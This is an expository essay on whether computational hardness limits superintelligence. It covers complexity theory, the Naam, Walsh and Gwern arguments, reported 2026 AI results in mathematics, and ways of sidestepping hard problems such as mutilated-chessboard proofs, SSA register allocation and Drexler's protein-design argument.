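# Avoiding hard problems instead of solving them: a reply to complexity-based limits on superintelligence

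## The objection from computational hardness and the reply to it

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. For many practical problems, the growth is so steep that no foreseeable computer could solve the large cases. Some critics of dramatic forecasts about AI argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would face the same limits as people however clever it was. They conclude that it would achieve less than the forecasts assume.

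One reply is that computational hardness is a real limit, but a capable agent seldom has to solve a hard problem in the form that makes it hard, because it can usually "sidestep" the problem by reaching the goal behind it another way.

### What makes a problem hard

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city on a list once, given the distances between the cities. Computer scientists call the general question a problem and each specific case, such as fifty particular cities, an instance.

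The obvious method is to list every tour and keep the shortest. Since neither the starting point nor the direction of travel matters, n cities have (n − 1)!/2 different tours. Ten cities have 181,440 tours, and twenty have about 6 × 10^16. A machine that checked a billion tours a second would need about two years for twenty cities and nearly ten million years for twenty-five.

The number of possible tours overstates the difficulty, because there are better methods than listing them all. The best algorithms that guarantee the shortest tour for every instance take roughly 2^n steps for n cities, or about a million steps for twenty cities. But each additional city doubles the work, so a hundred cities take about 10^30 steps. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. A problem is intractable when computing time grows so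 fast with the size of the instance that large instances can't be solved in practice.

These figures describe the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. Worst-case hardness may be a poor predictor of how hard a delivery firm's everyday routing problem is, and solvers have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can settle in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of at most 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP because anyone who has such a tour can add up its distances. A "no" has no comparable proof, since failing to find a cheaper route does not establish that none exists, as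 Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Theorists show this by reduction, a procedure that quickly translates any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a fast method for the second would also solve the first. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and P and NP would be the same class. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

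### The objection

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, made the argument in two blog posts quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a better one and intelligence increases enormously within a very short time, on the grounds that most real-world problems do not scale linearly. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet chemical simulation is still hard. His other examples included protein folding. He expected the design of minds to scale the same way.

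His first illustration supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. If the team has ability 1, the AI has ability 2 and can manage a design of difficulty 2, which gives the successor an ability of √2, or about 1.41. The example is not quite consistent, because by the same rule the team could not have built anything more intelligent than itself.

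Naam's second post starts from a more consistent assumption, that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. A hand calculation shows how squared difficulty then limits growth. Creating an intelligence of 2 takes four units of effort, which a designer of ability 1 can supply, so a designer of ability x can supply 4x units and reach an ability of 2√x. Successive generations have abilities of 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approach 4 without passing it. With linear difficulty, ability would double every generation. Naam reported that almost any non-linear difficulty gave this sort of convergence, and he thought exponential difficulty "not at all unlikely". The arithmetic is sound, but the exponent is a guess and, as Gwern observes, the model holds the available computing resources fixed.

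In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued more generally that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". If computing power doubles every two years, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps can handle one more city every two years, and an algorithm whose step count grows faster gains less. No increase in power helps with undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve for every instance. Walsh conceded that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that much of AI consists of heuristics, methods that often work well but carry no guarantee. But he maintained that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence will fail to solve some classes of problems even approximately.

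Both men were arguing against runaway growth. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and said so in the same paper. The broader thesis, that hardness caps what any superintelligence could accomplish in the world, takes more steps than either of them wrote down, and Gwern's essay tries to supply them. In paraphrase:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
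2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves instances only slightly larger than those its rivals can solve.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

Therefore, an AI that became the best agent would change little. If we also assume that many small effects add up to a small total, all AIs together would change little too.

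Gwern accepts that the argument is valid but judges all five premises questionable or false. Some are weaker than others. If an agent must find the exact optimum for every possible instance, the claims about small instances and slight advantages are close to textbook material, since a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more cities. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, that if the general problem behind a task is NP-hard, the agent has to solve that general problem. Gwern also disputes the later steps, arguing that faster hardware, better-engineered code, more computing resources, compounding advantages and large numbers of AIs could turn a slight edge into a large one.

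### How firm the hardness is

The objection holds only if the problems really are hard. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained that the field has no tools for proving strong unconditional lower bounds. Such a proof would show, without relying on unproved assumptions, that every algorithm for a problem must be slow. Researchers instead assume that certain problems are hard and derive the hardness of others from that. Fortnow listed some of the bolder assumptions, including the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in them, though he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon.

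On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which the strong version implies. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on/off switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition names a position for three of the switches and holds if at least one of them is in its named position. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of switches, or variables.

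Fortnow described OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Up to a polynomial factor, the new algorithm runs in time 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))), and it counts solutions as well as detecting them. Because log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c, so the hypothesis fails.

Anthropic's algorithm may overtake brute force only on very large inputs. If the constant hidden in the O were exactly one and the logarithms were to base 2, the fraction at a million variables would still be about 0.97, so the exponent would be about 970,000, compared with 1,000,000 for brute force. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reported that the algorithm overtakes brute force only beyond 10^10000 variables. That figure comes from a minor news site and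 needs caution, but the formula makes a crossover at a very large number of variables plausible.

Independent review was still under way in early December 2026. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who has long doubted the hypothesis, are helping to organise it. In their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they call the result a "claimed refutation". According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they asked OpenAI for all its raw data and warned against treating their participation as certification. Eurasia Review described the review as continuing and reported no verdict.

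Even so, a serious error now looks unlikely. OpenAI published a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each deduction. Such a check cannot establish that the formal statement captures what the mathematicians meant. Other researchers wrote simplified proofs within days. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an 18-page elementary proof in late November, and that they describe its main ideas as their own, with extensive help from ChatGPT. Fortnow thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast", though he had not verified OpenAI's proof himself.

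P versus NP stays open whatever the review concludes. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, because if 3-SAT needs exponential time, it has no polynomial-time algorithm, and P ≠ NP follows. Refuting ETH would rule out this way of proving P ≠ NP, but it wouldn't show that P = NP, because the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than every polynomial. If the reviewers found a fatal error in the refutation, ETH would again be an unproved conjecture, which can't settle P versus NP.

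The faster 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem either. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for that problem still take roughly 2^n time for n cities, because translating it into 3-SAT multiplies the number of variables. A natural translation needs one variable for every pairing of a city with a position on the tour, or n^2 in total, and an algorithm only slightly better than exponential in n^2 is far slower than 2^n. The many hardness results that researchers derived from ETH lose their support, but they may still be true. Computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his papers might need another look, according to an NDTV article relaying a WIRED report. In an interview carried by The Standard, Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, but said that later improvements might lead to better data analysis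 tools or require stronger encryption.

Other AI-made results from the same autumn point towards more hardness. In October OpenAI released a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, explained that the conjecture would make it NP-hard, for many optimisation problems, to find an approximation even slightly better than a standard technique achieves. That would further support Walsh's remark about approximate answers. Aaronson was "pretty sure" of the proof, though he added that no human yet seemed to understand it.

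In November both companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation of ETH and rose to 96 percent after the algebraic result. The year's news should change the debate about superintelligence by a similarly small amount. An agent that needs exact answers to large NP-hard problems in every case still faces about the same difficulty as before.

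### The reply

Gwern's essay lists seven ways round the claim that agents face NP-hard tasks, in roughly increasing order of practical importance. Hoping that an open conjecture will be resolved favorably belongs to the first and least important. The sixth is "changing the problem": people can often redefine a problem or adjust the environment so that the difficulty disappears and computers can use their strengths. For example, a warehouse robot navigates worse than a human worker, but it does well enough once there are barcodes on the floor. Gwern adds a maxim that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

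The 2023 forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* gives the shortest version of the reply. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no deterministic algorithm can solve arbitrary instances in polynomial time, whoever runs it. But this doesn't establish that any particular instance is hard. An agent may exploit some regularity in the instance, use a heuristic, an approximation or a randomised method, or find a way of "sidestepping the need to solve the problem entirely". The formal definitions support the point about instances, since any single finite instance has an algorithm that solves it immediately by printing the right answer, and so only an infinite family of instances can be NP-hard. However, the existence of that algorithm doesn't help an agent find the answer in the first place.

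The post opens with a much stronger claim, that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. Its author retreated somewhat in the comments, granting that some cryptographic schemes would probably defeat even a superintelligence and that other practical problems might impose hard limits too. But the author doubted that such limits would matter to an agent that could get its way by other means. As evidence, the author cited engines and computer processors, which people design even though a blind search through the possible designs would explode combinatorially. The author called this weak evidence, which seems right, because it shows that some design problems that look hopeless can be got around, but not how many. One commenter suspected that intelligence ultimately comes down to trying out possibilities, whatever tricks prune the search. Another objected that approximations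 introduce uncertainty, which accumulates over a long plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, for many years a leading proponent of the idea of an intelligence explosion, made a similar argument in an online exchange. He assumed P ≠ NP and had never expected a superintelligence to solve NP-hard problems. In his model of an intelligence explosion, nobody ever attempts an NP-hard problem, except for trivial instances of size twenty or so. The person he was debating had already argued that it is a claim about the world, and needs justification, to say that the problems on the way to an intelligence explosion are easy in principle or too small for the steep growth in running time to matter. Yudkowsky described a model in which the hard problems never come up, but he didn't explain in that remark why they wouldn't.

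Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, had argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, and in the same passage he mentioned that programs play chess and Go at superhuman levels. Gwern replied that chess and Go are computationally hard in the sense Myhrvold meant. The programs never solved either game because they needed only to play better than their opponents, which is an easier problem. Gwern also quotes Aaronson, who makes the same point about conflict between people and machines. Aaronson says that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers, and that machines would need only better imperfect heuristics than ours.

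### Five premises

The reply is easier to judge once its assumptions are laid out as plainly as Gwern laid out those of the objection. It needs five:

1. Hardness belongs to a problem statement, not to a goal.
2. Most goals can be served by several problem statements.
3. Some of those statements are tractable.
4. An agent can find a tractable one at bearable cost.
5. Solving it pays nearly as well as solving the original.

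A firm that wants its parcels delivered cheaply by evening could state its problem as finding the shortest tour of 200 addresses. The general form of that problem is NP-hard, but the goal of getting parcels delivered has no complexity class. The firm could also look for a tour within two percent of the shortest, divide the city into fixed districts, or install lockers so that the van makes twelve stops. Some of these alternatives are easy to work out, and if the easy ones save nearly as much money, the firm has no reason to solve the hard problem.

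The first premise is nearly true by definition. The others are factual, and each can fail. A goal may allow only one way to state the problem. For example, someone who wants to read a particular encrypted message may have no substitute for the key. Every available way to state the problem may be intractable. The loss from answering an easier question may be large, or may go unnoticed until late.

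The premise that finding a good restatement takes less work than solving the original problem deserves particular suspicion, because finding one is itself a search, and that search may be no easier than the one it replaces. People who cite a clever restatement as proof that hard problems can be avoided usually count the minutes it takes to apply and leave out the decades others spent finding it.

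If a superintelligence can sidestep hard problems for many important goals, it could achieve a great deal, and the thesis that hardness keeps its effects small is wrong. A single important goal for which sidestepping fails would be enough to refute the opposite claim, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on AI. Most of the interesting positions lie between these two, and the main ways of sidestepping hard problems challenge different premises.

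| Way of sidestepping | Premises under most strain | Where the doubt lies |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the same problem in a different form | 3 and 4 | The answer stays the same, so the payoff is safe, but an easier form may not exist or may take very long to find |
| Changing the goal to a solvable problem | 2 and 5 | The substitute may serve the original purpose badly |
| Accepting answers that are good enough | 3 and 5 | For some problems even a rough answer is NP-hard, and a small shortfall can be costly |
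| Observing and correcting instead of predicting | 2 and 5 | Correction can replace prediction only where mistakes leave time to recover |
| Building tools that do the hard part once | 4 | The cost comes first, and later uses have to repay it |
| Arranging the world so that the problem does not arise | 4 and 5 | Changing the surroundings takes resources and often other people's consent |

Goals that resist all of these methods test the first two premises. Cryptography provides examples, because an opponent has deliberately tied the goal to a single hard problem. The history of engineering is evidence about the last three premises, because it gives some idea of how often people found a workable substitute, how long they took and what they gave up.

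## Restating the same problem in a different form

The safest way to avoid a hard problem is to reformulate it, which means stating the same question in another form. The answer stays the same, so the only uncertainties are whether an easier form exists and whether anyone can find it.

### The mutilated chessboard

The philosopher Max Black published the standard example in 1946. Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two adjacent squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining squares?

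The direct approach is to place dominoes until some square can't be covered, then remove a few and try another arrangement. A single domino can lie in 108 positions, and these can be combined in an enormous number of ways. Failed attempts, however many, don't show that a covering is impossible.

Colouring the squares black and white in the usual way shows that the dominoes can't cover the board. Adjacent squares have different colours, so each domino covers one black square and one white square, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other. The same argument works for a board with a million squares on each side.

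Colouring the board doesn't change the answer, because any covering of the plain board would also cover the coloured one. But the colours show that the dominoes cover equal numbers of black and white squares however they are arranged, so the puzzle can be settled by comparing the two totals instead of searching through the arrangements.

### Why solvers struggle with it

In 1964 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed the puzzle as a "tough nut" for programs that prove theorems, and researchers still use it as a test. They usually translate it into conditions on on/off variables and give these to a SAT solver, a program that either finds a setting of the variables that meets every condition or proves that none exists. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, describes the standard translation, which leaves out the colours of the squares. Each possible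 domino position has a variable, which is on if a domino lies there. For each square, one condition, or clause, requires at least one of the positions covering it to be on, and further clauses prevent any two of them from being on together.

Most modern solvers rely on a rule of inference called resolution. The rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". A solver shows that a puzzle has no solution by applying the rule until it reaches a contradiction. Michael Alekhnovich proved in 2004 that the shortest resolution proof for the mutilated chessboard grows exponentially with the size of the board. The 2018 SAT Competition included boards from 15×15 to 20×20, and no solver finished either of the two largest within 5,000 seconds.

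The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons cannot occupy n holes unless at least two share a hole. This is obvious to anyone who can count, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of it also grow exponentially with n.

Both lower bounds are theorems that hold whether or not P = NP, but they limit a method of proof, and the underlying problem may still be easy. To decide whether dominoes can cover a board, an algorithm can look for a way to pair every square with a neighbour. This is a case of the matching problem, which has fast general algorithms, so the mutilated chessboard was never intractable. Solving it by colouring is evidence that a poor choice of representation and inference rule can make an easy problem look intractable, but not that reformulation can make an NP-hard problem easy.

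Stronger proof systems allow short proofs of both facts. One of them, extended resolution, lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. For the pigeonhole principle, the new variables describe a rearrangement. Suppose that n + 1 pigeons sat in n holes without sharing. The last pigeon leaves, and if another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole just freed. Now n pigeons sit in n − 1 holes without sharing. Repeating this step eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts the assumption that none share. Each step needs only a modest number of clauses, so the whole proof stays short.

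*Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) uses new variables to carry out a version of the colouring argument for the chessboard. Its proofs cross the board column by column and keep a running count that reflects the imbalance between the colours. They count modulo 3, so three wraps round to zero, which keeps the numbers small and still detects an imbalance of two. Kissat, a leading conventional solver, produced a proof of more than 65 million clauses for the 20×20 board. The new proofs stay below a million clauses for boards up to 140×140, or up to 384×384 if they turn repeated reasoning into reusable lemmas. The researchers could generate proofs for boards larger than 1,000×1,000, but checking them independently became impractical beyond 420×420.

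A better representation helps only if the method of reasoning can use it. Adding the colours to the formula would not have been enough for a resolution solver. One can keep only the clauses that require at least one domino on each square of the more common colour and at most one on each square of the other colour. Heule and colleagues point out that a formula of this kind is still hard for resolution, because removing clauses cannot shorten a resolution proof. The same formula is easy for cutting planes, a proof system that can add inequalities together. On the 8×8 board, adding them shows that there must be at least 32 dominoes and at most 30, which is a contradiction.

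### Whether solvers find short proofs by themselves

People designed the counting proofs. Solvers have also found short proofs automatically, but only for moderate sizes and with a lot of help from their designers.

In 2019 Heule, Kiesl and Biere presented a different argument for the chessboard in a proof system called propagation redundancy (PR). A PR proof may rule out an arrangement if it shows that another arrangement would do at least as well. For example, two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side, so the proof can forbid the horizontal pair everywhere. A similar swap lets the proof forbid a horizontal domino directly above two vertical ones. Forbidding both patterns throughout an n×n board takes a number of clauses proportional to n³, and an ordinary solver can then finish the proof quickly.

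The researchers noticed this argument while reading proofs that an experimental solver had generated. They concluded that programs should look for their own short arguments instead of imitating human ones. However, their largest proof, for a 50×50 board, came from a dedicated program they wrote to list the forbidden patterns, not from automatic discovery. The program took about a second to produce the proof.

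In *Encoding Redundancy for Satisfaction-Driven Clause Learning*, the same three researchers described SaDiCaL, a solver that searches for PR clauses itself. In 43.88 seconds, it proved that dominoes cannot cover the 18×18 board. Only one solver in the 2018 competition had proved this, and it took 828 seconds. SaDiCaL also proved the pigeonhole principle for 50 holes in under half a minute, while conventional solvers failed to prove it for 20 holes in an hour. On many simpler formulas, though, conventional solvers were faster.

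Much of this success depended on hand-crafted rules for choosing what to try next. Reeves, Heule and Bryant report in *Preprocessing of Propagation Redundant Clauses* that those rules exploit the usual form of the two puzzles, and that SaDiCaL performs worse when the constraints are encoded slightly differently. Their own tool, PReLearn, looks for short PR clauses before a conventional solver starts. With settings adapted to the chessboard, it found complete proofs for boards up to 24×24, the largest of which took about 82 minutes. But it could no longer solve the pigeonhole puzzle after the researchers shuffled the names of the variables, which doesn't change the puzzle. It improved a conventional solver's performance on about 15 percent of 671 formulas from past competitions.

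Looking for a shortcut can itself involve hard problems. Deciding whether a proposed clause is a valid PR clause is NP-complete, and in the competition tests only about one candidate in 200 passed PReLearn's check. *Learning Short Clauses via Conditional Autarkies* (Shah, Byrnes and colleagues, 2025) cites the NP-hard check as the reason existing versions of the technique take a lot of computation and are difficult to add to other solvers.

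A person who already knows a useful fact can spare the solver this search. Bryant and colleagues tested a conventional solver on the problem of colouring a 10×10 board with ten colours so that no queen's move joins two squares of the same colour. The solver failed to prove this impossible within an hour. It succeeded in 12.5 seconds once the researchers supplied and proved the fact that every row, column and long diagonal must contain all ten colours. This fact follows from the rules, so adding it does not change the answer. They left it to future work to make solvers discover such facts on their own.

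Translating a problem into clauses also discards information that could have guided the search. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal, 2011) proposed giving the solver a high-level description of the original problem, such as the graph from which the formula came. This helps when such a description is available, but whoever wrote it still has to find a good representation.

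### Why restating cannot remove NP-hardness

If P ≠ NP and a program can rewrite every instance of an NP-hard problem A, in polynomial time, as an instance of problem B with the same answer, then B must be hard too. Suppose the rewriting takes n² steps for an instance of length n, so that the new instance has a length of at most about n². If some algorithm solved every instance of B of length m in m³ steps, rewriting and solving together would take about n² + n⁶ steps. That is polynomial, so A would have a fast general method and P would equal NP. The same argument works for other polynomials.

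Theorists prove problems NP-hard by reduction, which means restating a known NP-hard problem as the new one. If the restatement takes only polynomial time and preserves the answer on every instance, the new problem is also NP-hard. Restating an NP-hard problem can therefore make it easy only if the restatement takes more than polynomial time or works on only some instances.

When rewriting a problem takes a lot of computation, the work has moved to an earlier stage. For example, a formula might consist of n conditions, "a₁ or b₁", "a₂ or b₂" and so on, all of which must hold. One can rewrite it as a list of alternatives, each of which picks one variable from every pair. In general, a formula in this form is easy to solve, because any alternative without a contradiction gives a solution. But n conditions produce 2^n alternatives, so thirty conditions produce more than a billion.

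Restating a problem can help even if it works on only some instances, provided those instances share a structure. In domino puzzles, each domino joins one black square to one white square, so solving the puzzle means matching the members of two groups, which is easy. Three-dimensional matching, in which each piece must join one member from each of three groups, is NP-complete, so no restatement that is quick to compute makes all its instances easy unless P = NP. How much reformulation would help a superintelligence depends on how often the instances it cares about have a structure that makes them easy to solve.

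### Register allocation in compilers

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, provide an everyday example of a restatement that made one step easy but left some of the surrounding steps hard. A processor does most of its arithmetic on values in registers, which are very fast storage slots, often only sixteen or thirty-two in number. The compiler has to assign variables to registers so that no two variables share a register while the program still needs both values.

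In the early 1980s Gregory Chaitin and colleagues at IBM treated register allocation as a graph-colouring problem. Each variable is a point, and two points are joined if the program needs both values at the same time. Each colour stands for a register, and joined points must have different colours. Deciding whether a given number of colours is enough is NP-complete, and any graph can arise from some program, so this form of register allocation is NP-complete too.

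Many compilers now convert programs into static single assignment form, or SSA, in which each variable receives its value at only one place in the program text. A variable that the programmer assigned in three places becomes three variables. In the mid-2000s several research groups showed that the graphs of SSA programs are easy to colour. The compiler visits each assignment after those that must run before it, and gives the new variable any free register. The SSA rule ensures that any earlier variable that conflicts with the new one is still in use at that point. If the program never needs more than k values at once, at most k − 1 registers are occupied when a new variable appears, so k registers are enough.

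SSA changes the original problem slightly by splitting each variable so its value can move between registers, whereas Chaitin's version keeps the variable in one register for as long as the program needs it. The compiler must then insert instructions that copy values where different paths through the program meet. Removing as many of these copies as possible, called coalescing, is NP-hard. If the program needs more than k values at once, the compiler must also "spill" some of them to slower memory, and finding the choice that slows the program least is NP-hard in general.

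The restatement still helps. A compiler can quickly find out whether there are enough registers, and it can use heuristics for spilling and coalescing, where a poor choice makes the program slower but not wrong. Those two steps are still NP-hard to solve optimally, but the compiler does not need the best answer.

### The unit-distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had used number theory to disprove a conjecture in geometry. The result is relevant to whether an AI system can find a useful restatement that experts have missed. It provides no evidence about escaping NP-hardness, because NP-hardness applies to problems with a growing family of instances, and the conjecture was a single open question.

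The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. As Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains, nine points in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a better arrangement and conjectured that nobody could improve on it by much. He put the maximum at n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

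Erdős's own arrangement already used some number theory. On a square grid, two points are √m apart if the horizontal and vertical steps between them, a and b, satisfy a² + b² = m, so counting pairs at that distance means counting the ways to write m as a sum of two squares. Away from the edges of the grid, each point has four others at distance 1, eight at √5, sixteen at √65 and thirty-two at √1105. Each m in this list has one more prime factor than the one before, and all the primes (5, 13 and 17) leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns the distance √m into 1.

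The grid points correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. These belong to a number field, a number system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members, here two. The model used fields of higher and higher degree. In such a field, the counterparts of the whole numbers form a regular lattice in many-dimensional space, and projecting a bounded piece of the lattice onto a plane gives the points.

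*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter proof that the nine mathematicians checked themselves. If f is the number of complex coordinates of the lattice, the construction gives at most A^f points and at least B^f/2 unit distances, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. For N points, the number of unit distances therefore grows at least as fast as N^(log B / log A). This exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, which contradicts the conjecture.

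In a worked example in the paper, the excess is only about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine, published a much better bound in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, he puts the gain at roughly one percent for each doubling of the number of points. The exact maximum is still unknown, since the best upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

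The mathematicians agreed that the result was important. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. They disagreed more about its originality. Letting the degree of the field grow without limit was new in this setting, but number theorists had known how to build suitable sequences of fields since the 1960s and had applied them to error-correcting codes and sphere packing. Thomas Bloom called the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's, and said it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Arul Shankar saw it as evidence that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood criticised the model's paper for failing to credit closely related earlier work.

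Wood believed the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the proof. But they had no particular reason to look, because most people who worked on the problem thought Erdős was right. Sawin also explained that the obvious generalisation, taking larger and larger sets of points from a fixed number field, gives the same bound as Erdős's whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail after a lot of work.

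Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities. He guessed that three hints would help an expert a lot here: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He admitted that this was speculation. If he is right, someone who knew the literature could have found the restatement by patient search. He also expected AI systems to soon solve many problems for which it would be harder to argue that the problem had been easier than it looked.

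We can't tell from this case how often such searches succeed. Wood noted that looking at one correct proof leaves out all the times AI systems claimed a proof and were wrong. Scientific American reported that outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

The method also doesn't carry over easily to neighbouring problems. Sawin examined two of them, the smallest number of different distances among n points in the plane and the largest number of unit distances in three dimensions. The natural approach using number fields meets serious obstacles in both, because each useful prime improves the count by a much smaller factor than in the original problem, too little to offset the loss from using fields of higher degree.

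## Changing the goal to a problem that can be solved

When every known form of a question is hard, an agent can look for an easier question whose answer would serve the same purpose. This gives up the main advantage of reformulation, because the new answer may serve the purpose badly. In protein design, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such a change of goal in print in 1981, before anyone knew how well it would work, and other researchers later tried it.

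### Drexler's argument

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Most proteins fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what they do. In 1981 chemists could not predict the shape of a natural protein from its amino acid sequence.

Drexler wanted to use proteins as parts for molecular machines, and a designer has to know what shape a new sequence will take. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), he argued that this didn't require solving the prediction problem first, because scientists and engineers need different things.

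Scientists want to predict the shape of every natural protein. This is difficult because organisms need their proteins to fold reliably but don't benefit from folds that chemists can predict. Random mutations rarely make a fold more stable or more predictable, so disruptive changes build up until the protein barely holds its shape. Natural selection removes them only at that point.

Protein engineers can choose which amino acid sequences to use, and they need to understand only enough proteins to get something useful in a reasonable number of attempts. With twenty choices at each position, a chain of 1,000 amino acids has 20^1000 possible sequences, or about 10^1300. Drexler supposed that only one random sequence in 10^9, or even one in 10^700, would fold predictably. The second figure still leaves about 10^600 sequences to choose from. He added that if protein design turned out to be intractable,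 chemists could switch to another chain molecule that coils predictably.

The argument replaces a question about all proteins with one about some proteins. This matters for computational hardness because a designer can choose easy instances of a problem that is hard in general. Similarly, anyone can multiply primes to produce a large number whose prime factors they know, although factoring a number that someone else supplies may be infeasible.

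### From "many exist" to "they can be found"

The existence of 10^600 suitable sequences doesn't help someone who picks sequences at random. If one in 10^700 is suitable, a random search needs about 10^700 attempts on average. At a billion billion sequences a second, a machine running since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36.

Nearly all of the narrowing of the search therefore has to come from design rules. Drexler wrote that an engineer could place electrically charged, water-attracting (polar) and water-repelling (hydrophobic) groups at strategic points, along with chemical bonds that hold parts of the chain together. He did not estimate how much such rules would narrow the search.

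A simple calculation suggests that such rules wouldn't have to be very precise. Suppose a rule picks out four of the twenty amino acids as suitable for each position. This fivefold reduction multiplies across the 1000 positions, so the number of sequences falls from 20^1000 to 4^1000, by a factor of about 10^699. If every sequence that folds predictably obeyed the rule, about one in ten of the remaining sequences would fold predictably.

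But this assumes that the good sequences resemble one another in a way that a rule can describe. If they were scattered at random among the 10^1300, we couldn't use a rule to find them. Which is true depends on chemistry, so we can't tell from Drexler's numbers.

*Role of the Biomolecular Energy Gap in Protein Design, Structure, and Evolution* (Fleishman and Baker, 2012) reviews experiments suggesting that the good sequences share a pattern. Random sequences almost never fold unless they follow certain arrangements of hydrophobic and polar amino acids. This is probably because hydrophobic groups gather inside the protein, away from the surrounding water, so their arrangement helps determine which parts of the chain end up in the middle.

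### What designers achieved

When Drexler wrote his paper, chemists had already made an artificial chain of 34 amino acids that interacted with RNA as intended. In a 1988 follow-up, he cited a more convincing success, a bundle of four helices called alpha-4, which William DeGrado and colleagues had designed from first principles while the general prediction problem was still unsolved. Its folded shape was stable by 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size. This fits Drexler's claim that engineers could choose sequences for stability in a way that natural selection does not.

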